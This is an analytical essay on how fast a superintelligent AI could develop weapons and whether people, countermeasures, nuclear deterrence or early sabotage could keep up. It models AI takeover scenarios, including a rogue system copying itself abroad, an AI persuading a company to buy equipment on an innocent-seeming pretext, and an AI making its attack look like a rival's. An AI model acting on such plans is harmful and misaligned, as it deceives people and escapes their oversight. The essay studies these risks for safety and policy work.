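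AI can also learn to predict results without solving the equations. Yudkowsky's main example, in a reply to the same essay, is AlphaFold 2, a 2020 program from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. He recalled people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence was unlikely to solve this problem. AlphaFold 2 largely solved it, although it is far short of superintelligence. He added that designing a protein should be easier than predicting the shape of a natural one, because the designer can pick proteins that fold simply and reliably.

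AlphaFold is a serious answer to sceptics because it shows that a problem can be too hard to calculate exactly and still be solvable in practice. But it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and nobody has collected such data for nanomachines. Another reader noted that AlphaFold still assigns low confidence to parts of its predictions, and that errors would build up in a machine with many parts. Learned methods are therefore likely to help most in fields with plenty of existing data, such as biology, and least with wholly new kinds of machine.

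In a recent search for catalysts, machine-learned predictions helped researchers decide what to test but didn't replace the tests. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes Sargent and colleagues' search for a metal alloy that would help turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. They trained a model partly on machine-learned estimates of how the chemicals would behave on each alloy, and human experts could inspect and edit its reasoning. Robots made the alloys and tested 30 of them in two hours. The team found a record-breaking catalyst in five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks by conventional methods.

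Simulation can also speed up laboratory work. According to DeepTech's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室* (2026), a team at the University of Toronto has developed an AI system that builds a virtual copy of a laboratory, works out which equipment is missing and plans the robots' movements. The system then completed real chemistry experiments. Rehearsing in a virtual laboratory is useful because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, a wrong command in a real one can break equipment, waste scarce materials or put people in danger.

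### Where checking is cheap

AI has advanced fastest in fields where a computer can check the result. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that in mathematics and the search for better programs, AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and score each one almost immediately and at almost no cost. Zitnik contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

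In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis from early December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Decompilation, rebuilding a program's source code from the finished program, changed just as suddenly. Hobbyists had spent years decompiling individual video games. In October, 404 Media reported that AI could now do much of the work and that decomp.dev, a website for the hobby, was closing. A computer can compare the rebuilt game with the original, so an AI agent can keep trying until the two match.

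But even software has slower stages. In September 2026 MIT Sloan reported on research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. The speed-up formula would give this result if writing code were about 36 per cent of the work behind a release and the rest went no faster.

Very rapid development is much more plausible for cyberweapons than for physical ones. A system that can get a copy of its target's software can test attacks on it as many times as it needs. But it can't be sure that the copy matches what the rival is running, and a superintelligent rival might change its software every day. A new physical weapon also faces unpredictable opponents, and somebody has to build it.

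### How fast laboratories work

An experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks shows the difference between doing many experiments and doing them quickly. They connected GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models, to an automated laboratory and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. R&D World reported that the system completed 36,000 experiments in six months with very little human help. According to the project's paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the system cut the cost of the protein by 40 per cent compared with the best previous method and raised the yield by 27 per cent.

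But it did this in only six rounds, as ManufacturingTomorrow reported, which works out at 6,000 experiments a round and one round a month. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* explains that an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. This is very useful when the experiments don't depend on each other, but if each round needs the results of the last, a leader one month ahead would have time for just one round at that pace. A superintelligence would presumably need fewer rounds than GPT-5 did, and the laboratory might have gone faster if speed had been the goal.

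Hebenstreit and colleagues collected other measurements. These are some of the clearest, along with the catalyst search.

| Work | With AI or automation | Usual time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a set of 20 compounds | 72 hours | 120 hours | 1.7 times |
| Protein engineering project | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 2 times |
| Finding a drug candidate for lung scarring | 18 months | At least 5 to 6 years | Over 3 times |
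| Catalyst search | 5 weeks | 60 weeks (estimate) | 12 times |
| 688 chemistry experiments | 8 days | Half a day each (estimate) | About 40 times |

The fortyfold gain applies to a long series of similar experiments, which a robot ran 16 at a time and a person would have done one after another. It doesn't mean that any single reaction finished 40 times sooner. The two largest gains also rely on estimates of how long people would have taken.

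The protein project shows how much time a laboratory can lose between experiments. It took six months, including shipping delays. The researchers thought better planning could cut the total to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. They expected most of this saving to come from organisation, without any new science. A superintelligence would probably be very good at organisation.

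Trials in people also slow drug development. After 18 months the company had a candidate for safety tests, and human trials normally take years more. A weapons designer wouldn't have to prove that its product was safe, but it would still need to find out whether the weapon worked, ideally without its rival noticing the tests.

Automated laboratories still depend on people. An article by Sisson (2026) in *Scientific American* is titled *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. A system at war with humans would need robots that could repair other robots.

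### How fast engineers have built new machines

*Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, looks at the history of hardware. Engineers have sometimes worked very quickly. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Apple took the iPod from first designs to shops in 290 days. Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus.

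All of these projects built on decades of earlier work. Technologies without such a foundation took much longer. The first mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after the first synthetic ones, and LEDs took at least 30 years to become good enough for ordinary lighting. The essay predicts that an AI system would likewise need at least 30 years before it could manage without human workers and suppliers.

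The essay's estimate of development time is probably far too long. As one reader objected, its historical figures include years when hardly anybody was working on the problem. The essay counts 40 years for the atomic bomb, starting from Einstein's work on relativity in 1905. But chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years later. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, took about three years once it was funded and treated as urgent. Rival AI systems in an arms race would also be working urgently.

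If a superintelligence could do everything in a project like the Manhattan Project ten times as fast, three years of work would take less than four months. That would fit within a seven-month lead but not a one-month lead. A tenfold speedup may be too optimistic, because the Manhattan Project had to build enormous factories as well as solve scientific problems.

Existing factories don't remove this delay. *Contra EY* quotes the commenter anonymousaisafety, who points out that even highly automated factories make only certain products. People have to change the machinery before a factory can make anything else, and they still bring in materials, move parts between production lines and finish the products. Making a new chip from raw materials takes about 14 to 24 weeks, even when the right machines are already in place. A leader that was one month ahead and needed better chips for its attack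 would lose its lead before the first chip was ready.

A superintelligence could shorten that process by designing faster machines, but somebody would first have to build and install them. It could also prepare long before the attack by persuading a company to order the equipment for a seemingly innocent reason. Much of the physical work might then be complete when the race began, so the rest of the attack could be quick.

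### The missing estimates

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long particular technologies would take to develop, although much depends on it. In July 2026 Epoch AI argued that people had thought much less about how hard particular things would be to develop than about how capable AI might become. It quoted Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a civilisation of superhuman AI agents would probably invent molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce systems far better than human experts, but whether those systems could build such machines in a couple of years is a separate question.

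In the proposed method, a researcher first chooses a technology and defines it precisely, then assumes how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and finally estimates how long development would take and what it would require. Changing the assumptions shows which ones affect the estimate most. For example, if making the AI workers think ten times as fast barely changes the development time but doubling the number of robots halves it, the robots are the bottleneck.

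Epoch AI answers the objection that people can't predict technology that far ahead by citing people who did. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. The examples also show that a technology can be possible long before anyone can build it, and a war planner needs to know how long that gap would be.

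Another objection is that humans can't model a superintelligence. The suggested response is to start with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AI workers who each match the best human experts. If these workers could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Otherwise, the estimate would at least show what held them back, and people could debate whether greater intelligence would remove that obstacle.

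Such an estimate for a war between AI systems would also have to account for a rival that is developing its own technology and may interfere. Epoch AI's one example, Binder's solar power estimate, concerns energy rather than weapons. Premise 5 therefore depends mostly on general arguments about speed. This may not change soon, because a detailed public estimate for a new weapon could help someone build it.

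## Whether humans could field countermeasures in time

Premise 6 is that people couldn't field defences against new weapons in time. In Bostrom's fastest case, nobody notices anything until it is too late to respond, but most other versions of the scenario give people days, months or years. Whether that is enough depends on how long people take to respond and how often new attacks appear.

The Lag-Attack-Defense model doesn't help much here. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built it for fights between AI systems and give two reasons why it doesn't fit a war against humans. The model depends on how far one system's takeoff lags behind another's, and humans don't have a takeoff. It also borrows from cybersecurity the idea that one attack can defeat a target permanently and one defence can make it permanently safe. Disempowering humanity would probably take something more like a conventional war,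 so they recommend economists' models of conflict instead.

### From noticing an attack to stopping it

Before a countermeasure can protect anybody, people have to notice the attack, identify the attacker, decide what to do, design the countermeasure and deploy it. Suppose this takes 30 days: 5 to notice the attack, 3 to identify the attacker, 4 to decide, 8 to design and 10 to deploy. If AI makes noticing and designing ten times as fast, those two steps shrink from 13 days to 1.3, but the response still takes 18.3 days. Physical tests limit weapons designers in the same way, though for countermeasures most of the remaining delay comes from institutions.

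| Step | What AI can speed up | What still depends on institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Searching logs, sensor data and satellite images | Keeping the records and acting on alarms |
| Attributing | Comparing an attack with earlier ones | Sharing secret evidence and convincing allies |
| Deciding | Working out the options and their likely results | Legal authority and political agreement |
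| Designing | Writing software fixes, choosing drug candidates | Safety trials and access to test sites |
| Deploying | Installing software, running factories | Budgets, permits and thousands of separate owners |

Organisations can take a long time to notice a break-in. In the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* reports that some spies using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM remained for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they may have deleted the evidence of how it got in. Mandiant also found that the criminal group that breaks in sometimes hands its access to a second group in less than 30 seconds, so a minor alert can become a serious break-in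 before anybody has read it.

Some countermeasures don't require attribution. A company can fix a software flaw without knowing who exploited it, and a vaccine works no matter who released the virus. But a government has to identify the AI system responsible before it can retaliate or shut that system down. With several superintelligent systems in the world, one of them could make its attack look like a rival's, and human investigators would depend on other AI systems to detect the deception.

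AI could shorten decision-making more than any other step, but speed is also most dangerous there. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described air-defence systems that have been able to fire without human approval since the 1980s, because missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. These systems have made mistakes, such as when American Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in 2003. Scharre expects this kind of machine control to spread over the next several decades, because an army that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't.

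Paul Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can follow, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, but no equivalent authority can pause a war.

A slow human decision can also prevent a disaster. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Scharre sees no good way to check whether an AI system would do as well as Petrov, since nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like. The Soviet Union tried to automate part of this judgement with a program that estimated the likelihood of an American attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. KGB officers, who had an incentive to send in reports, filled the program with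 worthless data.

A countermeasure can take much longer to deploy than to design. Moderna shipped its first batch of Covid vaccine for testing about six weeks after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until that December. Most of that time went on human trials. A government facing an engineered plague might skip some trials, at the risk of giving millions of people a vaccine that didn't work.

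### How often defenders are exposed

A simple model shows how the length of the response matters. If a new attack appears every *a* days and its countermeasure takes *c* days, then:

share of time exposed = c ÷ a, up to a maximum of 1

If defenders take 30 days to counter each attack and a new attack appears every 60 days, they are exposed half the time. If a new attack appears every 30 days, they are always exposed. If one appears every 10 days, they face three unanswered attacks at any moment, because the first countermeasure arrives just as the fourth attack begins.

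The formula assumes that attacks arrive at regular intervals, that each one needs its own countermeasure, and that every countermeasure takes the same amount of time and works completely. It also assumes that defenders can work on any number of countermeasures at once. If attacks arrive at random but at the same average rate, some periods of exposure overlap and leave longer quiet periods, so the share of time exposed is 1 − e^(−c/a), where e is about 2.718.

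| Average days between attacks | Exposed, regular attacks | Exposed, random attacks | Average number unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 100% | 63% | 1 |
| 10 | 100% | 95% | 3 |

The assumption that defenders can work on every countermeasure at once is optimistic. If they could develop only one at a time, each taking 30 days, and a new attack appeared every 10 days, they would face 36 attacks in 360 days and finish 12 countermeasures. The backlog of 24 unanswered attacks would keep growing.

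Not every attack would need a new countermeasure, because some defences work against many attacks. Filtered air protects people from many different germs, and a computer with no connection to the internet is safe from most remote attacks. If existing defences stopped four out of five new attacks, one would get through every 50 days instead of every 10. If defenders took 30 days to respond to each of these, they would be exposed 60 per cent of the time.

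If AI made both attacks and responses ten times as fast, defenders would be exposed for the same share of the time as before. They would be in more danger if AI sped up attacks more than responses. Suppose new attacks used to appear every 60 days and now appear every six, while response time has fallen only from 30 days to 18.3, as in the earlier example. Defenders who used to be exposed half the time would now face about three unanswered attacks at once.

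Humans could be exposed without being defeated, since an attack might do little damage or the attacker might have no reason to use it. The model also applies poorly to a single attack that kills most people within hours. A three-day response would then be as useless as a thirty-day one, and only defences already in place would matter.

### The race to fix software

The best measurements of the race between attacks and countermeasures come from software. In 2018, attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its fix came out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In Google Cloud's latest figures, attacks began an average of seven days before the fix. These averages cover only exploited flaws, so they don't mean that attackers find most flaws first.

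Releasing a fix doesn't end the danger, because attackers can still target anyone who hasn't installed it. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the company fixed it in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

Many organisations install fixes slowly. The median time to fix a critical flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in the year to October 2025, according to CPO Magazine's summary of data from the American telecoms company Verizon. Organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of such flaws, down from 38 per cent the year before. They also had about 50 per cent more to fix, so the problem looks like a growing backlog. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes the same pressure on the people who receive reports of new flaws. Some programmes that collected these reports, including one for the widely used tool cURL, have closed because they couldn't keep up.

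If attacks on a flaw start seven days before a fix is released and an organisation installs the fix 43 days after release, the organisation is exposed for 50 days. This figure is rough because it adds an average from one set of data to a median from another. But an organisation affected by a new flaw like this every 10 days would have about five unpatched at any time, so it would never be safe by the model's standard.

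Most organisations survive this because attackers have limited time and go after the easiest or richest targets. AI removes some of that protection. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC's account of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks, warned that an AI agent can take minutes to find a forgotten password or access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The agents search exhaustively, learn from their failures at once and cost little to run. As Martin reported, several of the tools behind these attacks began as software for testing an organisation's own defences.

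According to the NCSC's November findings, the attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warns that later tools may be stealthier. It believes that standard security practices would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. This is evidence that defenders can counter present AI attacks. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably be harder to detect and wouldn't need to rely on forgotten passwords.

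### Whether AI would help defenders as much

Defenders will have AI too, so comparing superintelligent attackers with unaided humans may seem odd. In software, AI is already shortening the design step. According to Martin, Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in early November that AI lets developers find and fix flaws faster than ever.

History gives some support for optimism. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, easy-to-use hacking tools caused similar alarm in the 2000s. Attackers used them, but so did security teams, and the tools soon became part of ordinary testing. The commentary predicts that new AI tools will expose some organisations for a while, until defenders adopt them. Defenders will catch up if each wave of tools causes only a temporary shock like this, but during a takeoff the next wave might arrive before they have adapted to the last one.

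The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also argues that attackers and defenders can't use AI in quite the same way. An attacker whose agent crashes a server has lost one target and can try another, but a defender whose agent crashes the same server may have shut down a hospital. Defenders therefore have good reason to test and supervise their agents, which takes time.

Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the NCSC's warning that using AI to find more flaws could make matters worse without a process for prioritising and fixing them. AI can write the fix, but someone still has to decide whether to interrupt a factory or a bank to install it. In December the NCSC advised installing fixes within hours, but the median time is 43 days.

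Britain hopes to automate more of its cyber defence. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a planned network of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants it because attackers with AI can already cut the search for weaknesses before an attack from weeks to minutes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the system would share information between organisations during attacks and automatically block dangerous websites and networks across the country. Each organisation would control its own agents.

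Cyber Shield could shorten nearly the whole chain, including deployment, because the participating organisations would agree in advance what the agents may do. But the NCSC admits that it faces "significant delivery challenges" and plans to begin with limited trials. The system's access would also make it an attractive target, because a superintelligence that gained control of the agents protecting a country's infrastructure could use them to attack that infrastructure.

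### Jammers, nets and new codes

Unlike software fixes, which cost almost nothing to copy, physical defences have to be manufactured and delivered. The war in Ukraine shows how quickly armies can adapt. In 2024 the defence analyst Daniel Patt told the American Congress that GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, because Russia had learned to jam them. An attacker that introduced a comparable new weapon every six weeks would always have one that worked.

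Russia started jamming quickly partly because it already had the jammers. Drone makers then replaced the radio link with a thin optical fibre that trails behind the drone, and by 2025 both armies were flying these drones. Soldiers responded by hanging nets over roads, a cheap defence that also works against a drone with much better software.

AI-driven weapons won't necessarily favour the attacker. Scharre notes that the front lines in Ukraine have barely moved, partly because drones let each side see the other gathering troops for an assault. Ukraine also neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with explosive boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars, sinking or damaging warships worth hundreds of millions. People with cheap, well-chosen weapons can sometimes hold off a stronger opponent. But a superintelligence could use cheap weapons too, and it might learn to use them well much faster.

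Replacing today's encryption is a much slower countermeasure. A large quantum computer could break the codes that protect most internet traffic, so in 2016 the American standards agency NIST asked cryptographers to propose new ones. It published the first standards in August 2024. The following March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave organisations until 2028 to find where they use the old codes and make a plan, until 2031 to replace the most important ones, and until 2035 to finish. Design took about eight years, and deployment would take another eleven on that timetable.

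But governments started this work long before anyone had a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption. A countermeasure that takes 19 years is quick enough if defenders have 20 years' warning. Even then, an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them once it has such a computer, so starting early protects future secrets better than past ones.

A new weakness in the replacement codes could restart part of this process without warning. NIST has standardised codes that rely on different mathematical problems, so defenders have a backup if somebody breaks one. Switching to the backup would still take time unless organisations have designed their systems to change codes easily.

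### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Nuclear retaliation is the most important defence that governments have already prepared. A country with a secure second-strike capability can survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate devastatingly, so attacking it is close to suicidal even for a much stronger opponent. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) notes that Russia can resist American pressure even though the American economy is about 15 times as large. If AI can't undermine this deterrent, it may not give any government a decisive strategic advantage.

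Winter-Levy and Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think deterrence will probably hold. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find every missile submarine at the same moment. Radar barely works through seawater, which also distorts sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors, but a defender could confuse it by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

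On land, crews can move missile launchers at night, hide them under nets or in tunnels, and build decoys. Most of these defences are low-tech, so the defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's.

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of finding each of five submarines would have only about a 77 per cent chance of finding all five, if the searches were independent. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one surviving submarine could destroy most of the attacker's large cities.

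An attacker also can't rehearse a full first strike, though it can practise tracking its own submarines and shooting down its own missiles. Testing malware on a rival's nuclear command network could start a war by accident. Even if an attack disabled that network, the rival might still retaliate. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with orders to follow if the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch missiles after its leaders were dead.

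An opposing analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence in two to five years. It considers only whether this is technically possible, not whether a government would do it. In the most feasible version, the attack comes without warning in peacetime, when the enemy's missiles and bombers are all in known places, apart from the missiles on a few submarines at sea. Missiles launched from close to the coast arrive in under 10 minutes, while the enemy's leaders need at least 15 to understand what is happening and order a response.

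The attacker would then rely on missile defence to stop whatever survived. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. At that rate, an attacker would have to fire 13 interceptors at each warhead to be 99 per cent sure of stopping all 200 from one submarine, or 2,600 in total, even if interceptor failures were independent and there were no decoys. In the analysis's scenario, AI makes interceptors so cheap that a country could afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

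The two sides disagree less about the technology than they seem to. Winter-Levy accepts that the crucial question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other countries can adapt, and that a fast takeoff could create periods of dangerous vulnerability. The counterforce analysis accepts that defenders have good options, such as building more weapons or keeping more of them on alert. Its estimate depends on the attacker's AI finding ways around these measures faster than the defender can introduce them. In the exposure model, this means new attacks would have to appear more often than the defender could produce countermeasures.

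The leader would also have to stay ahead for two to five years. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, from the same series, defines this "breakout time" as how long somebody would need to control the superintelligence. A seven-month lead wouldn't be enough unless the leader held its rivals back. The estimate is for AI that is very good at engineering but not necessarily superintelligent, so a superintelligence might need less time. It would still have to build and launch the interceptors, and rivals would probably notice 100,000 new satellites, although the analysis suggests disguising some orbital weapons as data centres.

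Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, because even a temporary failure of the enemy's communications could give the attacker time to destroy the enemy's mobile launchers and submarines. They recommend that governments start looking now for flaws in their nuclear systems that AI could exploit. Governments can finish this review before anyone develops such an attack, and without predicting when a superintelligence will arrive.

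Part of the case for deterrence is that human leaders would hesitate to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on a machine's advice. The United States didn't use its brief nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't accept it. An AI system making its own decisions might not have these inhibitions. A rogue system with copies abroad would also have less to fear from retaliation, so nuclear weapons are a weaker defence against it than against a government that has a superintelligence.

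### Stopping a project early

Governments could avoid the race between weapons and countermeasures by stopping a dangerous AI project before it produced any weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will do this, because they have reason to sabotage the project if a country seems about to gain control of the world through AI or to lose control of its AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and expect it to discourage countries from trying to gain such control.

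The response would start with spying, followed by secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data, and then open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. If these failed, a country might bomb the data centre or threaten something unrelated to AI. Secret sabotage may be hard to distinguish from bad luck, because the results of large training runs are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong.

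Protecting an AI project from attack would be very difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it once it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people, and letting rivals inspect the centres to confirm that they contain nothing dangerous. AI inspectors might eventually check a project's code and report only whether the project had followed the rules.

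Early sabotage makes designing and deploying a countermeasure much easier, since it is simpler to damage a data centre than to invent a defence against an unknown weapon. The difficulty moves to noticing the project and deciding to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why governments might get this wrong:

- Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost relatively little to develop.
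- Progress may come in sudden bursts that end before a rival has understood them.
- Many laboratories, often with several sites each, are working on advanced AI.
- Spying can itself provoke a crisis, particularly as a country that learns how far its rival has got may also steal the technology.

Even a fairly accurate warning system would cause many unnecessary attacks. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance in any year of being close to a dangerous breakthrough. Spies raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time when the rival is close, and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. Only about a third of alarms would then be right, so a government that always acted on them would sabotage roughly two harmless projects for every dangerous one. If it waited for certainty, it might fail to stop the dangerous project.

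A policy meant to prevent a war between AI systems could also start a war between governments. Each side would know that the other faced the same choice, and a country that expected an attack on its data centres might attack first.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is more optimistic about detection, at least on the Chinese side. It argues that China has strong reasons to follow American AI closely and intelligence services capable of doing it. Good spying reduces both kinds of error, but it can't give a government more time than the takeoff allows. If analysts and ministers need 60 days to confirm a warning and agree on a response, they can stop a project that reaches superintelligence a year after the first clear sign, but not one that gets there in a month.

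*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack and recommends mutual restraint, assurances between governments and greater resilience. Resilience is useful even if nobody detects the danger in time. Restraint and assurances could give governments more time to build resilience, but only if each side believes the other is keeping its word.

Sabotage is least useful once an AI system has escaped. In Veld's story, destroying one data centre in December would have accomplished little, because Agent-4 already had copies in many countries. The same attack in August, before Agent-4 existed, could have prevented its creation, but nobody yet had the evidence to justify an attack.

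## What happens to humans when AI systems compete

People who failed to stop a dangerous AI project, or to defend themselves against it, would depend on what the competing systems wanted from them. They could be in any of four positions:

- They are bystanders if AI systems fight only each other. Many people could still die if one system destroyed a power grid to shut down its rival's computers.
- They are a target if a system deals with them before it deals with its rivals, perhaps because they could switch it off or build another competitor.
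- They are allies if at least one system cares about them or needs their help.
- They are owners or traders if peace lasts and AI systems respect their property or buy things from them.

A single decision can change people's position in a conflict between AI systems. For example, a country that lends its data centres to one system gains an ally but becomes a target for that system's enemies.

### Whether many systems are safer than one

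Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, people have roughly a 10 per cent chance of being safe. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be better off with these defenders than relying on a single system to be aligned. Even if few systems are aligned, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

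The argument depends on how many defenders people need. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a "critical mass" of aligned systems without giving a number. If each system's alignment is independent of the others', the chance of having enough defenders is:

| Share of systems that must be aligned | One system | Ten systems | A hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
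| At least 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost zero |

As the number of systems grows, the aligned share settles near 10 per cent. People are then almost certain to have enough defenders if they need a smaller share than that, and almost certain to have too few if they need a much larger one. The share they need depends partly on how easy people are to attack. If any one system could release a deadly plague, the defenders would have to stop every hostile system. With nine hostile systems and a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, they would stop all nine only 39 per cent of the time.

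Alignment failures probably wouldn't be independent, because developers train their models in similar ways. If a flaw in a shared method made all ten systems fail together, people would have a 10 per cent chance of ten defenders and a 90 per cent chance of none, which is no better than having one system. In a less extreme case, the shared method might be equally likely to be useless or to give each system a 20 per cent chance of being aligned. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one defender among ten falls from 65 per cent with independent failures to 45 per cent. Exact copies of a system don't improve the odds, so none of the more than a dozen governments running Agent-4 in Veld's story gains a defender by it.

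A long war could also kill people whichever side won, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge. Suppose one defender among ten systems is enough to protect people, so that ten systems give them a 65 per cent chance of safety if there is no war. A single system would be safer only if war had more than about an 85 per cent chance of killing everybody. But the danger of war might return every year, whereas people would take the risk of a single system only once. If war had a 5 per cent chance of killing everybody each year, people would be worse off with ten systems after about 37 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for many systems tentative, partly for this reason.

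### What people could bargain for

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether a peaceful bargain with a far more capable AI would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI, which is a higher standard than survival. The model, published in November, treats the world's resources as a single quantity that humans and AI divide.

AI makes resources more productive, so people need fewer of them. If each unit becomes ten times as productive, a tenth of the world's resources gives people as much as all of them did before. An AI that is indifferent to people still loses output on every unit it leaves them, so it will give up that tenth only if people have some leverage over it. They have leverage if the AI needs their work, institutions or infrastructure, or if they could damage it when bargaining fails. The AI will accept the deal only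 if:

share people need < output lost without human cooperation + output people could destroy

Both terms on the right are fractions of what the AI could produce with all the world's resources. Suppose the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without human cooperation, and people could destroy another 5 per cent. Their leverage is then 35 per cent, above the 10 per cent they need. If robots take over most human work and the AI's dependence falls to 3 per cent, people's leverage falls to 8 per cent, which is too little to secure the deal. An AI that needs nothing from people will concede the 10 per cent only if they could destroy more than 10 per cent of its potential output.

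The share of output that people can threaten to destroy shrinks as the AI grows. If people could destroy 20 units of output and the AI can produce 100, they threaten a fifth of the total. If the AI's capacity grows to 400 and people's weapons stay the same, they threaten only a twentieth. People would still have enough leverage if AI had meanwhile made resources forty times as productive, because they would then need only a fortieth. Mohseni doubts that human needs can keep shrinking like this, since technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point.

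Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Mohseni measures human welfare as:

welfare = 1 − e^(−productivity × share)

Before AI, productivity was 1 and people had all resources, so their welfare was about 0.63. Suppose productivity is now 10, but the AI has to leave people only 4 per cent of resources to keep them working. Their welfare would then be about 0.33, or 52 per cent of what it was. If a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with 50 per cent of their former welfare, they would be right to accept the peaceful outcome, even though they would lose nearly half their welfare.

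Without leverage, people would have to rely on the AI's concern for them. In Mohseni's model, an aligned AI gives some weight to human welfare and the rest to its own goal. Once it no longer needs people or fears them, the weight on human welfare must be more than:

(capability × share people need) ÷ (capability × share people need + welfare before AI)

Capability is the amount of its own goal that the AI achieves with each unit of resources. If people need a tenth of the resources, the minimum weight is about 61 per cent at a capability of 10 and 99.4 per cent at a capability of 1,000. If the AI's goal is insatiable, the minimum weight approaches perfect alignment as capability grows, but if the goal can be satisfied, it stops rising. This pattern matters more than the exact percentages, which mean little because they depend on the units.

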